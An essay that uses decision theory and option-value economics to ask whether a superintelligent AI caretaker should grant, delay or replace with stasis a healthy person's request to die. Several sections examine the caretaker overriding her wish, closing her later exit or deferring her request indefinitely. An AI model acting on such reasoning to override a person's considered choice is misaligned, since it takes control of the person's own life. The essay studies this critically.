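# Reversible stasis in place of death: what a superintelligent caretaker could offer a person who asks to die

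## What a caretaker has to decide, and what makes death irreversible

Reversible stasis is a state without experience or ageing from which someone else can bring a person back. It is one of several things a caretaker could offer a person who asks to die. A caretaker here is a very powerful agent that wishes people well and can grant, delay or prevent their deaths. It is usually imagined as a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. The policy a caretaker should follow is a separate question from what any individual should do about their own life.

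Suppose a caretaker runs a world in which nobody ages or falls ill. Edith, who is 412 and healthy, tells the caretaker that her life has been good and is now complete, and that she wants to die. She has been thinking about this for decades, she shows no sign of despair, and nobody is pressuring her.

The caretaker can grant Edith's request to die or refuse it. It can also delay, promising to grant the request if she repeats it in ten years. Or it can offer her stasis, in which she loses consciousness now, as she would in death, but the caretaker can still wake her. Neither delay nor stasis is what she asked for, but both postpone an act that nobody can reverse. How much that helps depends on what the caretaker might get wrong.

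### Two ways of getting it wrong

The caretaker cannot be certain what is best for Edith, and she may be mistaken about it herself. It could make either of two errors. One is a premature death, in which it grants her request and ends a life she would have come to value again. The other is an unwanted life, in which it refuses and keeps her in a life she has rightly finished with.

Neither a premature death nor ten years of unwanted life can be undone, but people usually call only the death irreversible. If the caretaker turns Edith down today, she can ask again next year, whereas she can't ask for anything once she is dead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those working hours never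 come back. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how narrowly someone describes it. The caretaker can end the condition "Edith is still alive" tomorrow, but no one can undo "Edith spent her 413th year alive against her will."

The usual label therefore needs a better basis. Philosophers of punishment have looked for one because a state can wrongly execute or imprison a person. In *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment*, Yost (2011) starts from Michael Davis's distinction between two kinds of revocability. A penalty is absolutely revocable if the state can put the person back exactly where they were before, which it cannot do for any serious penalty. A penalty is substantially revocable if the state can compensate the person so well that they would consider the bargain worth it. Short imprisonment is often revocable in this second sense. Yost expects that most people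 would accept a wrongful arrest and two days in jail in exchange for $100,000 and a loud public declaration of their innocence.

Davis also argued that execution can pass, because people have interests that outlive them. To present the argument fairly, Yost imagines a terminally ill father who has lived for his daughter's future. The state executes him for a murder he did not commit, discovers the mistake, clears his name and pays the daughter a million dollars. The father might well have chosen that over his few remaining months. Yost leaves open whether this compensates him, but replies that righting a wrong takes more than compensation. The state must also give the person back control over their life, meaning the freedom to direct their actions towards their own aims. It can do that only for a living prisoner. In his later chapter, *The Impermissibility of Execution* (2023), he does rely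 on compensation, arguing that the wrongly executed cannot enjoy what the state owes them.

Control is the more useful idea for Edith's case. A caretaker that has kept her alive too long can return control to her at any time by granting her request, but if it let her die too early, there is nobody to return control to. The comparison with punishment is imperfect, because the executed prisoner loses control against his will, while Edith exercises control by asking to die and loses it if the caretaker refuses. Compensation is part of what makes a short wrongful imprisonment seem mild, but Edith would be harder to compensate, because most of what a caretaker could offer would improve a life that, if she is right, she has no further use for.

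Irreversibility alone is not a sufficient reason for caution. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, whose loss is permanent but calls for no special precautions. The change must also be serious and for the worse, and he adds that every option may involve irreversible losses. If Edith has judged her life correctly, her death is irreversible but not a mistake. The argument for delay depends on the chance that she has judged it wrongly and that this would become clear with time. Under those conditions, keeping a later choice open has extra value, which economists call option value.

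The errors also differ in how easily anyone notices them. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, a paper about predicting recovery from coma, describes this problem in hospitals. If doctors are too hopeful, the patient survives, often in a condition he or she would never have found acceptable, and everyone can see that the forecast was wrong. If doctors are too pessimistic and stop treatment, the patient dies as forecast, which leaves no sign of the error. Clinicians therefore get strong feedback when they are too hopeful but none when they are too pessimistic, and the paper warns that the resulting bias may reinforce itself.

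A caretaker would face a similar problem. Some of the people it kept alive would resent every year, while others would change their minds and be glad. It would learn nothing from the people whose requests it granted at once, since none of them could report that they would have changed their minds. So it could get evidence about wrongly keeping people alive, or wrongly letting them die, only by holding people. A caretaker that wants to improve its judgement therefore has a further motive for holding Edith, which serves future petitioners more than her.

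### Irreversible and permanent

Law and medicine have had trouble saying what makes death final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains that under the American legal standard, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a person is dead if they have irreversibly lost circulation and breathing, or if they have irreversibly lost every function of the brain, including the brainstem, which drives breathing and wakefulness. Britain's medical code uses a single brain-based standard, the loss of the capacities for consciousness and for unaided breathing. Many philosophers prefer a third view, that a person dies when they permanently lose the capacity for consciousness, even if the body still breathes, but no country's law has adopted it. A sleeper or a patient in a reversible coma keeps that capacity, so neither is dead on this view.

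All these standards require that return be impossible, but "impossible" can mean different things. The neurologist James Bernat proposed a distinction, which *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* summarises. A loss of function is *irreversible* if no known technology can restore the function. It is *permanent* if the function will not restart by itself and nobody will intervene to restart it. Permanence therefore depends partly on what people intend to do. Every irreversible loss is also permanent, but a permanent loss may be one that somebody could have reversed.

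A hospital patient's heart stopped five minutes ago. A bypass machine, which oxygenates blood outside the body, would restore his circulation, but the staff do not connect it because he left an instruction refusing resuscitation. If death requires an irreversible loss of circulation, he is not yet dead, because the machine would work. If a permanent loss is enough, he is already dead, because no one will use the machine. A second patient is in the same physical state but left no such instruction, and a team is connecting him to the machine. He is not dead on either standard. So if a permanent loss is enough, whether a patient is dead can depend on what other people are about to do.

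In practice, hospitals declare death based on permanence rather than irreversibility. Surgeons removing organs after a donor's circulation has stopped usually wait five minutes to rule out a spontaneous recovery, though *The ethics of donation and transplantation* once listed waits from two minutes in Pittsburgh to twenty in Sweden. Bernat defends the practice in *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination*, calling permanence a perfect surrogate for irreversibility that lets doctors declare death sooner.

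His critics think the surrogate has replaced the thing it stood for. *When are you dead enough to be a donor?* points out that doctors could still restart some patients' lost functions after five minutes or considerably longer, and that defenders of the practice nearly always concede this. *Death, unity, and the brain* objects that a person whose heart will not restart by itself can still be alive, as successful resuscitations show. It adds that the test is partly self-fulfilling, because deciding not to intervene makes recovery less likely. These are strong objections to permanence as an account of what death *is*, but weaker ones to it as a rule for when doctors may stop, which is what hospitals need it for.

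The gap between "permanent" and "irreversible" is far wider for a caretaker than for a hospital. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* notes that in advanced health systems, death after cardiac arrest can come only once staff have stopped resuscitation or decided against it. If a caretaker can restart almost any body, hardly any loss of function is irreversible, and nearly every death is permanent only because the caretaker doesn't reverse it. The distinction also applies to the opposite error, wrongly refusing a request to die. A caretaker that refuses Edith's request could still release her on any later day, so her unwanted life is reversible, but it is permanent if the caretaker will never release her.

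### Death as loss of information

Ralph Merkle, an advocate of cryonics (storing the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them), proposed a criterion for death that does not depend on the medical equipment available. Under this criterion, called information-theoretic death, a person is dead once the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so badly disrupted that no one could recover them even in principle. As long as enough structure survives for someone to infer what was there, the person is not dead, even if the heart and lungs have stopped. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* (Andrade and Redondo, 2023) contrasts this criterion with the medical ones. *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* compares today's clinical death to switching off a computer, and information-theoretic death to dissolving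 the computer in acid. In *Information-Theoretic Death*, Merkle gives cremation as a clear human example.

The table below shows how the answers differ. The rows on stasis cover the case where circulation and brain activity have stopped and the caretaker can restore them.

| Situation | Irreversible loss of function | Permanent loss of function | Information-theoretic death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart stopped five minutes ago; a machine would restart it; nobody will use it | Not dead | Dead | Not dead |
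| Same heart; a team is connecting the machine | Not dead | Not dead | Not dead |
| Stasis; the caretaker will wake the person | Not dead | Not dead | Not dead |
| Stasis; the caretaker never will | Not dead | Dead | Not dead |
| Cremation | Dead | Dead | Dead |

Merkle's criterion comes closest to the finality that worries a cautious caretaker, because it marks the point after which even unlimited skill cannot help. But it assumes that a person survives wherever their memories and character do, and Andrade and Redondo discuss a problem with that assumption. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man named Charles whose apparent memories match Guy Fawkes's life in every detail that anyone can check, and denied that Charles is Fawkes. If he was right, a caretaker that rebuilt Edith from a perfect record might produce someone who remembers being Edith but is not her. Andrade and Redondo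 answer that no criterion of identity holds up and that identity may be an illusion. A caretaker doesn't have to accept that conclusion if it keeps Edith's own brain intact and wakes it, since the doubt about Charles arises from memories that appear in a different body.

### Three kinds of substitute

A caretaker that wants to avoid the final act can offer Edith delay while conscious, temporary unconsciousness, or long preservation.

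Delay while conscious is a fixed waiting period between the person's request to die and the caretaker granting it, during which she goes on living as before. She can reconsider, and the caretaker can watch whether she does. She also bears any suffering or tedium during that time.

Temporary unconsciousness removes that burden by letting her sleep through some or all of the interval. Her body keeps ageing unless the caretaker has stopped ageing, as in Edith's world. She cannot change her mind while asleep, so any useful new information has to come from the outside world or from how she feels when she wakes.

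Long preservation is stasis in the full sense, because experience and ageing both stop and the state could last for centuries. Nobody has yet preserved a human being this way and revived them. Minerva (2021), in *Cryonics*, described revival as not yet technically feasible and said it might never be, and in 2026 Bored Panda's *People Are Paying Over $200K To Be Frozen After They Are Gone* could cite no successful case. Doctors have achieved something similar for short periods by cooling patients until the brain's electrical activity stopped and then reviving them unharmed, as Cryonics Archive's *Various meanings of death*, a text by cryonics advocates, notes.

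Whether stasis grants Edith's request depends on the waking terms, the rules for who may wake her, when and for what reason. Stasis looks like the gentlest of the three options because it gives her the end of experience she asked for and the caretaker gives up nothing. But if the caretaker intends to wake her, it has not granted her request, however long she sleeps. If it intends never to wake her, she is dead by the standard hospitals apply to a stopped heart, and the caretaker has granted the request while keeping the power to change its mind.

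## The value of waiting for a patient with a one-in-ten chance of a good future

Economists analyzed irreversible mistakes before philosophers applied the idea to death, and their early cases concerned land. A government must decide whether to build in a wild valley before it knows how much people will come to value the valley as it is. The standard method was to build if the expected benefits exceeded the expected costs. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and two papers by the economist Claude Henry from the same year showed that this method can lead to too much building. A government that waits can still build next year, or leave the valley alone if it turns out to matter more than anyone thought, but once it has built, it can no longer act on that discovery. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict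 such development to some extent.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows the effect with small numbers. A project costs 1 unit of welfare and later pays back either 2 units or nothing, with equal odds. On average it breaks even, so the standard method gives no reason to wait. But a planner who can wait to learn the payoff will build only if it is 2. She then gains 1 unit half the time, which averages half a unit, or slightly less if later gains count for less. Economists call this half unit the quasi-option value, meaning the value of what someone learns by waiting, given that they do wait.

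Firms have the same problem when they buy machines they can't convert to another use. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, imagined a country that imports its energy and whose suppliers have just formed a cartel. Its firms can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, and the right choice depends on whether the cartel lasts. Many may buy neither until they know. Closing a business is hard to reverse too, and Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, noted that firms often stay open for long periods while losing money. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, brought this work together by comparing an investment that can wait with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. They also suggested, briefly, that the theory might apply to marriage and suicide.

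Burri (2019), in *The option value of life*, developed that suggestion into a full philosophical argument. She treats death as an irreversible withdrawal from life and asks when staying alive is in a person's own interest, setting aside their obligations to others. She argues that waiting has option value under three conditions. The person must be able to postpone the choice. The choice must be at least partly irreversible, because otherwise they could act now and undo it later at no loss. And they must expect to learn something that removes some of their uncertainty while they can still act on it.

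Burri's everyday example is a doctoral student considering a £1,000 laptop. Within four days she will hear whether she has got a job that comes with a computer, and her chances are about even. Buying today has an expected gain of £2,285, so the standard method recommends it. Waiting is still better, because she saves the money if she gets the job and loses only a few days' use of the laptop if she doesn't. Burri puts the advantage of waiting at about £302, but she counts the lost days of use twice. Counting them once gives an advantage of about £400.

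### A life worth 500 points

A patient learns that she has a progressive, incurable disease. She will probably suffer persistent pain for years, but in some people the symptoms stay mild. Burri gives her a 90% chance of a painful future and a 10% chance of a largely enjoyable one.

Burri compares the outcomes by scoring whole lives. If the patient dies today, her life will have been worth 500 points. If she lives on in pain, the bad years will lower the total to 400, and if she lives on and the symptoms stay mild, it will rise to 600. This scoring comes from the deprivation account of death, which holds that dying is bad for someone if she would otherwise have had a better life. Length alone adds no points, and Burri rejects the contrary view of Frances Kamm, whose "Limbo Man" prefers a longer future even though it contains no more good.

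Death today looks better by the standard method. It has a 0.9 probability of sparing the patient a loss of 100 points and a 0.1 probability of depriving her of a gain of 100 points, so its expected value is 80 points higher. Burri finds this reasoning in Hamermesh and Soss's 1974 economic theory of suicide and, as an unstated assumption, in much of the later literature.

The method leaves out the patient's ability to choose again. If she waits, she can live on if the news is good and still ask to die if it is bad. The value of waiting therefore depends on whether death remains available to her after she agrees to wait. The expected values in the table follow from Burri's three scores, assuming that waiting itself does not make her worse off.

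| Policy | If the future is painful (90%) | If it is enjoyable (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death today | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Waiting with an exit, and news comes in time | 500 | 600 | 510 |
| Waiting with an exit, but no news comes and she dies later | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Waiting without an exit | 400 | 600 | 420 |

If the patient has an exit and the news arrives in time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 600 = 510, 10 points more than death today. Without an exit, waiting is worth 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 600 = 420, 80 points less than death today.

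Ten points is a narrow margin, a tenth of what the painful years would take from her. Waiting is worthwhile only if the wait itself does less harm than that. Burri's example of a harmful wait is a painful period in which doctors try combinations of drugs to find one that controls the symptoms. If the patient could simply wait and see, the harm would be close to zero.

In a harder version of the case, the patient can discover that her future is painful only by living through the start of it. She then loses by waiting only if the news is bad, so waiting can be worthwhile even if she would lose slightly more, up to about 11 points. If the pain were spread evenly over nine years, she would have to learn the bad news within the first year for waiting to be worthwhile. A caretaker with better medicine could help without interfering with her choice, by finding a test that gives the answer sooner.

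Traeger compares the two main definitions of option value, which differ in whether they subtract the burden of waiting. The quasi-option value is the value of the news alone, so for this patient it is 10 points however unpleasant the wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to postpone, so it falls to 4 points if the burden of waiting is 6, and to zero if the burden is 10 or more. When a caretaker tells someone that waiting has option value, the person should ask which definition the caretaker means, because the news can have value even when the burden of waiting outweighs it.

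### What happens when the caretaker closes the exit

Without the option to die later, the value of waiting falls from 510 to 420. Waiting then leaves the patient 80 points worse off than dying today, instead of 10 points better off. If a caretaker persuades her to wait because her future might turn out well, and then refuses to let her die when it doesn't, it has taken away the advantage that made waiting worthwhile. It might have other reasons for refusing, such as a belief that nobody should ever help a person to die, but it can't also claim to be protecting her options.

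An unreliable exit does nearly as much damage. Suppose the caretaker promises to grant a later request, and the patient believes it will keep the promise with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth 420 + 90*q*, which is more than 500 only if *q* is above about 89%. If she put the probability at 80%, she would be better off dying today, even if the wait were painless. So a caretaker that wants people to wait has a strong reason to make its promise hard to break and to let people see that it has kept earlier ones.

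Burri draws a similar conclusion about medicine. A patient is in a coma after an accident. The doctor says that he may never wake, that if he does he will probably have brain damage so severe that his life is not worth living, and that he has a slim chance of a good recovery. The family must decide whether to begin life support. If nobody may end his life later, treatment could trap him in a life not worth living, so it may be in his interest not to start. If euthanasia would be available, the family can keep him alive while they find out, and this is probably best for him as long as he is in no pain. Burri supports this point by citing Julian Savulescu's 1994 paper on the value of subsequent euthanasia. She adds that the family's request for treatment is then not unreasonable, although the expense might still make treatment the wrong choice overall.

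The coma case differs from the patient's in one respect. Someone who wakes from a coma with severe brain damage may be unable to ask for anything, so another person would have to choose euthanasia for him. Burri accepts this and argues for making non-voluntary euthanasia available as well as voluntary. But the value of that option then depends on how well the other person judges whether his life is worth living, which is the judgement a caretaker was supposed to be unsure about.

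### Why only the good news counts

A small model in Burri's appendix generalizes the argument by adapting a result that Bernanke proved about investment. A firm should commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Only possible bad news affects when to commit, because a firm that waits can still invest if good news arrives. Economists call this the bad news principle.

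For death the principle is reversed, because the irreversible step is to leave life. The mistake that a person could regret is having missed a good future, so Burri calls her version the "good news principle". In her model a person lives through a first period that is bad on balance, then learns whether the second will be good or bad, and chooses again. Waiting is better than dying at once if the expected good exceeds the cost of waiting:

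(1 − *p*) × *G* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of bad news, so 1 − *p* is the probability of good news. *G* is how much the good future would add, and *C* is what the person loses during the wait. For Burri's patient, the left side is 0.1 × 100 = 10, the same limit as before.

The formula has no term for how bad the bad future would be. Suppose the painful years would reduce the patient's life to 100 points instead of 400. If she had to choose once and for all, death today would be better than living on by 350 points rather than 80. But waiting with an exit would still be worth 510, because she would leave before the painful years began.

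That result holds only if the exit is secure. If the caretaker might break its promise, the severity of the bad future matters again, because a patient with a worse future to fear needs a more reliable promise. In the original example, waiting is worthwhile only if the patient is more than 89% sure of the exit. In the version where pain would reduce her life to 100 points, she would need to be more than 97% sure.

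The formula is harder to apply to Edith, the healthy 412-year-old who considers her life complete, than to the patient. The patient is waiting to learn how her disease will develop, but Edith has been thinking about her request for decades, and nobody has said what she might learn in the next ten years. If her days are pleasant, *C* is close to zero or negative, and a very small chance of good news is enough to justify a delay. If they are tedious, a caretaker that wants her to wait ten years should be able to tell her what it expects her to learn and roughly how likely that is.

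Another difficulty is that a superintelligent caretaker can always imagine a future in which *G* is enormous. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a future worth 20,000 extra points has an expected value of 20, which would outweigh a loss of 10. By that reasoning, the caretaker could postpone almost any death. The formula doesn't prevent this, so the limit has to come from evidence about the odds and from a date on which the wait ends.

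### What the model assumes

Burri lists most of the model's idealisations herself. The model has only two periods. Later well-being counts as much as earlier well-being, dying adds no harm of its own, and the amounts of good and bad at stake do not change over time. She thinks a more complex model could relax most of these assumptions without changing the main result.

The model's restriction to two periods matters more for a caretaker than for a hospital. In the model, news arrives after one wait and the person then decides, but in a world without ageing the news may not arrive. If Edith loses 6 points by waiting a year and the caretaker still expects an answer worth 10 next year, the same calculation favours waiting again. After ten such years she would have lost 60 points, even though each decision to wait was correct by the caretaker's own calculation.

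Burri also assumes that people are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. Suppose that waiting lowers the patient's total by 8 points. She then has a 90% chance of ending with 492, which is worse than the 500 she would have if she died today, and a 10% chance of ending with 592. The average is 502, so a risk-neutral person would wait, but a cautious person could reasonably decline. Burri says that her main points still hold if people are moderately risk averse, which is plausible when waiting does the patient almost no harm and less so when it raises the average by only a couple of points.

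The single cardinal scale is the assumption that fits Edith worst. On a cardinal scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in value, so the step from 400 to 500 equals the step from 500 to 600. Burri needs such a scale to multiply values by probabilities. She also needs good and bad to build up over identifiable stretches of a life, and she accepts that a formal analysis is limited to theories of well-being that allow this. When Edith calls her life complete, she may be describing its shape as a whole. She might agree that each further year would be pleasant and still think that another three centuries would make her life worse as a whole, as extra chapters can spoil a finished novel. A caretaker that added up the pleasant years would then have misunderstood why she asked to die.

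Burri acknowledges that people who feel suicidal rarely weigh their interests calmly, and that talk of option value is unlikely to influence them. Her argument is more relevant to the policies of those who respond to them. She hopes it could help limit paternalistic intervention, which overrides people's choices for their own good, to cases where the wish to die rests on a mistake.

### Taboos against suicide

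Dixit and Pindyck drew a different lesson for policy. They thought people who take their own lives often "project the bleak present into an equally bleak future" and so ignore the chance of improvement, and that religious and social taboos can correct for this by discouraging suicide. People who overlook the value of waiting then behave more as they would if they had considered it.

Burri agrees about the mistake but rejects a taboo as the remedy, because it burdens everyone, including people with severe suffering and little chance of improvement, and discourages anyone from telling the cases apart. She would rather relieve the suffering and help people examine whether their situation is as hopeless as it seems. She thinks euthanasia should be open only to someone whose wish to die does not rest on such a projection.

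Another objection follows from her own figures. Someone who ignores option value sees death today as 80 points better than living on, so a taboo would have to make death more than 80 points worse to hold her back. If the taboo still applies after she has waited and received bad news, it also removes more than 80 of the 100 points she would have gained by using the exit. A taboo strong enough to make her wait therefore removes most of the value of waiting. Lifting the taboo after bad news would avoid this, but then somebody would have to distinguish one case from another, as Burri wants.

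A caretaker has less excuse than a society for using a measure that treats everyone alike. Dixit and Pindyck were describing communities that cannot assess each person's prospects. A superintelligent caretaker presumably can, and it could instead tell the patient her chances.

### When the exit comes too late

Being able to die later protects people only from harms that stop when they die. Burri gives the example of a person who has fallen in love with a best friend's partner and believes the feeling is mutual. The person expects to give in, and thinks that betraying the friend would ruin their own life beyond repair. If the person waits, the feelings might fade. But if the person gives in, dying afterwards would not remove the betrayal from the life they have lived.

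On the patient's scores, the bad outcome would then be 400 with or without an exit, and waiting would be worth 420. Burri says only that, if the person is right about what makes a life go badly, it is "much less clear" that option value favours staying alive here. That is a lot to assume, because people do recover from having wronged a friend, and someone in the middle of such a crisis is badly placed to judge that they could not.

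The example is also weaker in a caretaker's world than in ours. The person fears committing a particular betrayal, and a caretaker has many ways to make that less likely, starting with helping them move away. Stasis would prevent it for as long as the person was unconscious.

### A present self who does not trust a later one

Burri treats the patient as a single decision-maker who wants the same things now and later. Ponthiere (2022), in *Life as a Trust Game*, drops that assumption and argues that an exit can then make a person less willing to go on living. In the trust game, which he borrows from experimental economics, one player decides whether to invest in a second, who may or may not repay. In his version, the players are the same person at two times. The present self invests in the later self by staying alive, since the later self would otherwise never exist.

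The present self gives death today a value of 1 and scores the other outcomes against it. A good future is worth *x*, a bad future that the later self endures is worth *y*, and a bad future in which the later self chooses to die is worth *z*. These numbers measure what the present self thinks of each outcome now, not how each outcome will feel at the time. As before, *p* is the probability of bad news. If the news is bad, the later self will want to die, but the present self would rather it kept living, so *y* is greater than *z*.

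With an exit, the present self expects the later self to use it after bad news, so living on is worth (1 − *p*)*x* + *pz*. Without an exit it is worth (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*. The present self will choose death today if there is an exit, and life if there is none, whenever

1 − *py* < (1 − *p*)*x* < 1 − *pz*

If *x* = 1.2, *y* = 0.9, *z* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.4, the three terms are 0.64, 0.72 and 0.92, so the inequality holds. Living on is worth 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80 with an exit, which is less than 1, and 0.72 + 0.36 = 1.08 without one, which is more than 1. The exit was worth 90 points to Burri's patient, but it is the reason this person would choose to die. Ponthiere's figures, *x* = 2, *y* = 1, *z* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.75, give the same pattern.

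The result depends on a disagreement between the two selves. If the present self would approve of the later self's decision to die, an exit makes living on more attractive, as Burri says, and if it doesn't mind either way, the exit makes no difference. The present self must also doubt that the later self would endure the bad future. Otherwise it would score living on at 1.08 even with an exit. Finally, bad news must be likely enough for the disagreement to matter.

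Ponthiere's example also depends on an unusual set of preferences. The present self values death today at 1 and death after bad news at only 0.2. Ponthiere attributes this to the present self regarding the later death as disloyal, a poor return on its investment. A person might also feel that a death chosen in desperation would spoil the end of their life in a way that a death chosen calmly would not. Burri's patient has no such reason, since she fears years of pain and the option of dying later would protect her from them. Ponthiere has shown that this option does not always make waiting more attractive, but that does not refute Burri's main claim that staying alive *frequently* has option value. Ponthiere's paper does not seem to have drawn a published reply.

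The trust game suggests that a caretaker should let the person choose whether to have an exit. Someone with the preferences in the example would accept a wait in which the caretaker promised not to release her, since she values that at 1.08. But if the news were bad, the caretaker would be holding someone who wanted to die, on the instructions of an earlier self who would not have to live through it.

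## When waiting costs the sleeper nothing

Someone in dreamless stasis feels none of the pain or tedium that can make waiting a burden. Suppose Edith accepts stasis in place of the death she asked for, and the caretaker agrees to wake her if it learns something that would make her life worth resuming, and otherwise to let her die. The burden of waiting, *C*, is then zero, so Burri's condition for waiting, (1 − *p*) × *G* > *C*, holds if there is any chance of good news.

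If the chance of good news in the coming year is one in a million, and the news would add 100 points to Edith's life, another year of stasis has an expected gain of 0.0001 points. She loses nothing by waiting, so even this small gain means the caretaker should wait. If no news comes, the caretaker makes the same comparison the next year and gets the same answer. It therefore postpones her request every year and never grants it, without ever refusing it.

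The outcome depends on how the odds change. If the chance stays at one in a million every year, good news will almost certainly come eventually. But suppose the chance is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. All the later years together add less than another 1%, so the chance that good news ever comes is just under 2%. Edith will then probably sleep for ever, even though waiting was the better choice in each year's calculation.

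On Burri's scoring, Edith loses nothing even if she never wakes, because stasis adds neither good nor bad to her life and the total is the same as if she died today. Anyone who objects to endless deferral must appeal to something other than that total, such as that she asked to die and the caretaker never let her.

### Options that nobody should use early

Finance has a similar result about options. An American call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on any day until the option expires. The economist Robert Merton showed in *Theory of rational option pricing* (1973) that nobody should exercise such an option early if the share pays no dividend.

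Suppose the fixed price is £100 and the share trades at £120. A holder who waits earns interest on her £100, and if the share falls to £80, she will have avoided paying £100 for it. Kwok, in *American Options*, calls this protection the option's insurance value. She could miss only dividends by waiting, and this share pays none.

The sleeper's position looks similar, but a right to die is more like a put than a call, because the person who uses it gives up something of uncertain value for a fixed result. Ikeda (2013), in *A Contingent Claim Analysis of Suicide*, models it as an American put, with the value of a person's future wages in place of the share. Wages are a poor measure of a life, but the model captures the value of postponing an irreversible decision, even when prospects are so poor that the person would choose death if waiting were not possible.

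Merton's result does not apply to puts. Suppose the holder can sell for £100 a share that has become worthless. She will never get more than £100, and every year she waits costs her the interest on it. Kwok explains that when interest rates are positive, there is always a share price low enough that exercising early is best. For a person who is awake and in pain, relief corresponds to the £100, and getting it sooner is better. So a caretaker cannot use the theorem about calls to justify making that person wait.

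For the sleeper, however, the argument for endless delay applies again. Kwok adds that if the interest rate is zero, nobody should exercise a put early either, because the holder gains nothing by having the money sooner. Edith's position in stasis is similar. She already experiences nothing, so an earlier death would not bring that relief any sooner.

Most options expire, which eventually forces a decision. Samuelson (1965) considered warrants, which are call options that a company issues on its own shares. Some are perpetual, meaning they never expire. The existing theory implied that holders would never convert a warrant before it lapsed, and that a perpetual warrant should cost as much as the share itself. Samuelson called this paradoxical and said it did not fit the facts. Edith cannot sell her right to die the way an owner can sell a perpetual warrant, so if the caretaker never finds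 it best to honour that right, all she gets from it is the chance of good news.

### A wine that keeps improving

The philosopher John Pollock described endless delay in a 1983 puzzle, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary wine eventually goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves for ever. Pollock asks when its owner should drink it. Whatever day she chooses, the next day would be better, but if she always waits, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

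In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe a puzzle and cite Pollock's wine as a related one. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The man accepts, but every evening, when he is about to leave Hell, God offers him the same deal again. Each deal looks good, so he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell. They argue that his mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will accept.

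Their harder puzzle, Satan's Apple, does not depend on that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. So Eve is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does about the others, but if she reasons this way about every piece, she has to leave the Garden.

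Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she doesn't have to take every piece just because each is worth taking. She should settle on some large finite number, although no number is best. They compare this to God letting someone choose any finite lifespan. If the benefit of extra years levels off, the person should pick a very large number. If the benefit keeps growing at the same rate, we can say only that a longer span is a better choice than a shorter one.

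If Eve decides piece by piece, she needs a way to bind herself to a stopping point. She can plan to stop after a million pieces, but when she gets there she will have as good a reason to take another as she ever had. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that someone who cannot bind herself may make only rational choices and still end in disaster. They imagine an endless row of advisors who each decide about one piece, cannot influence one another, and care only about Eve. Each should advise her to take the piece. A caretaker reasons the same way if it reviews Edith's case once a year and asks only whether one more year would be good for her.

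*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) challenges a defense of standard decision theory which holds that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves. Meacham argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. A caretaker may not need to settle the dispute, because it can probably bind itself.

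It is less clear whether the caretaker has a reason to do so. Eve loses the Garden and the wine's owner never gets her drink, but on Burri's scoring Edith loses nothing by sleeping for ever. The puzzles therefore support a binding limit on stasis only if never granting her request to die harms or wrongs her in a way the scoring leaves out.

### Rules that end the wait

Economists often prevent endless delay by discounting, which means giving later benefits less weight. This can work for the wine, because the owner will drink it once the yearly improvement is too small to make up for the delay. It does not work for Edith, because even a heavily discounted chance of good news is worth something to her, and she gains nothing by dying sooner.

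The caretaker could instead promise to let Edith die after 1,000 years if no good news has come. It would have to make the promise binding, because when the date arrived it would calculate that waiting another year was better. The date would also be arbitrary, and good news might come the year after.

An arbitrary date can give people a reason to stop waiting for a better one. According to UCLA Anderson Review, *Wall Street Journal* columnists Dorothy Gaiter and John Brecher kept hearing from readers who did not know when to open a treasured bottle of wine. In 2000 they launched Open That Bottle Night, held on the last Saturday in February, for wine that people were saving for an occasion that never arrived.

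Another possible rule is to stop when the chance of good news becomes too small to bother with. David Schmidtz's *Rationality Within Reason* (1992) distinguishes optimizers from satisficers by when they stop searching. An optimizer stops when the expected gain from searching further is less than what she would give up by continuing, so if she gives up nothing and might still find something, she never stops. A satisficer stops when she has something good enough.

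A satisficing caretaker might let Edith die once the yearly chance of good news fell below one in a million. But it would have to justify that limit, and it couldn't do so from its own calculation, by which even a one-in-a-billion chance is worth waiting for.

Edith could set the date or the limit herself before she loses consciousness. Her choice would be no less arbitrary, but people often make arbitrary choices about their own lives, and she would not owe anyone a justification. But she could not change her choice while asleep.

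A more modest rule would let Edith's request break ties. If the caretaker expected no good news, it would score waiting and death the same and do as she asked. This rule would rarely apply, because a superintelligence can nearly always think of some discovery that might change her mind.

### Limbo Man and the wish to be finished

So far, only a loss in the total value of Edith's life has counted against stasis. Frances Kamm's Limbo Man would spend time unconscious just to put off his life being all over. His case shows that people may also care about when their lives end.

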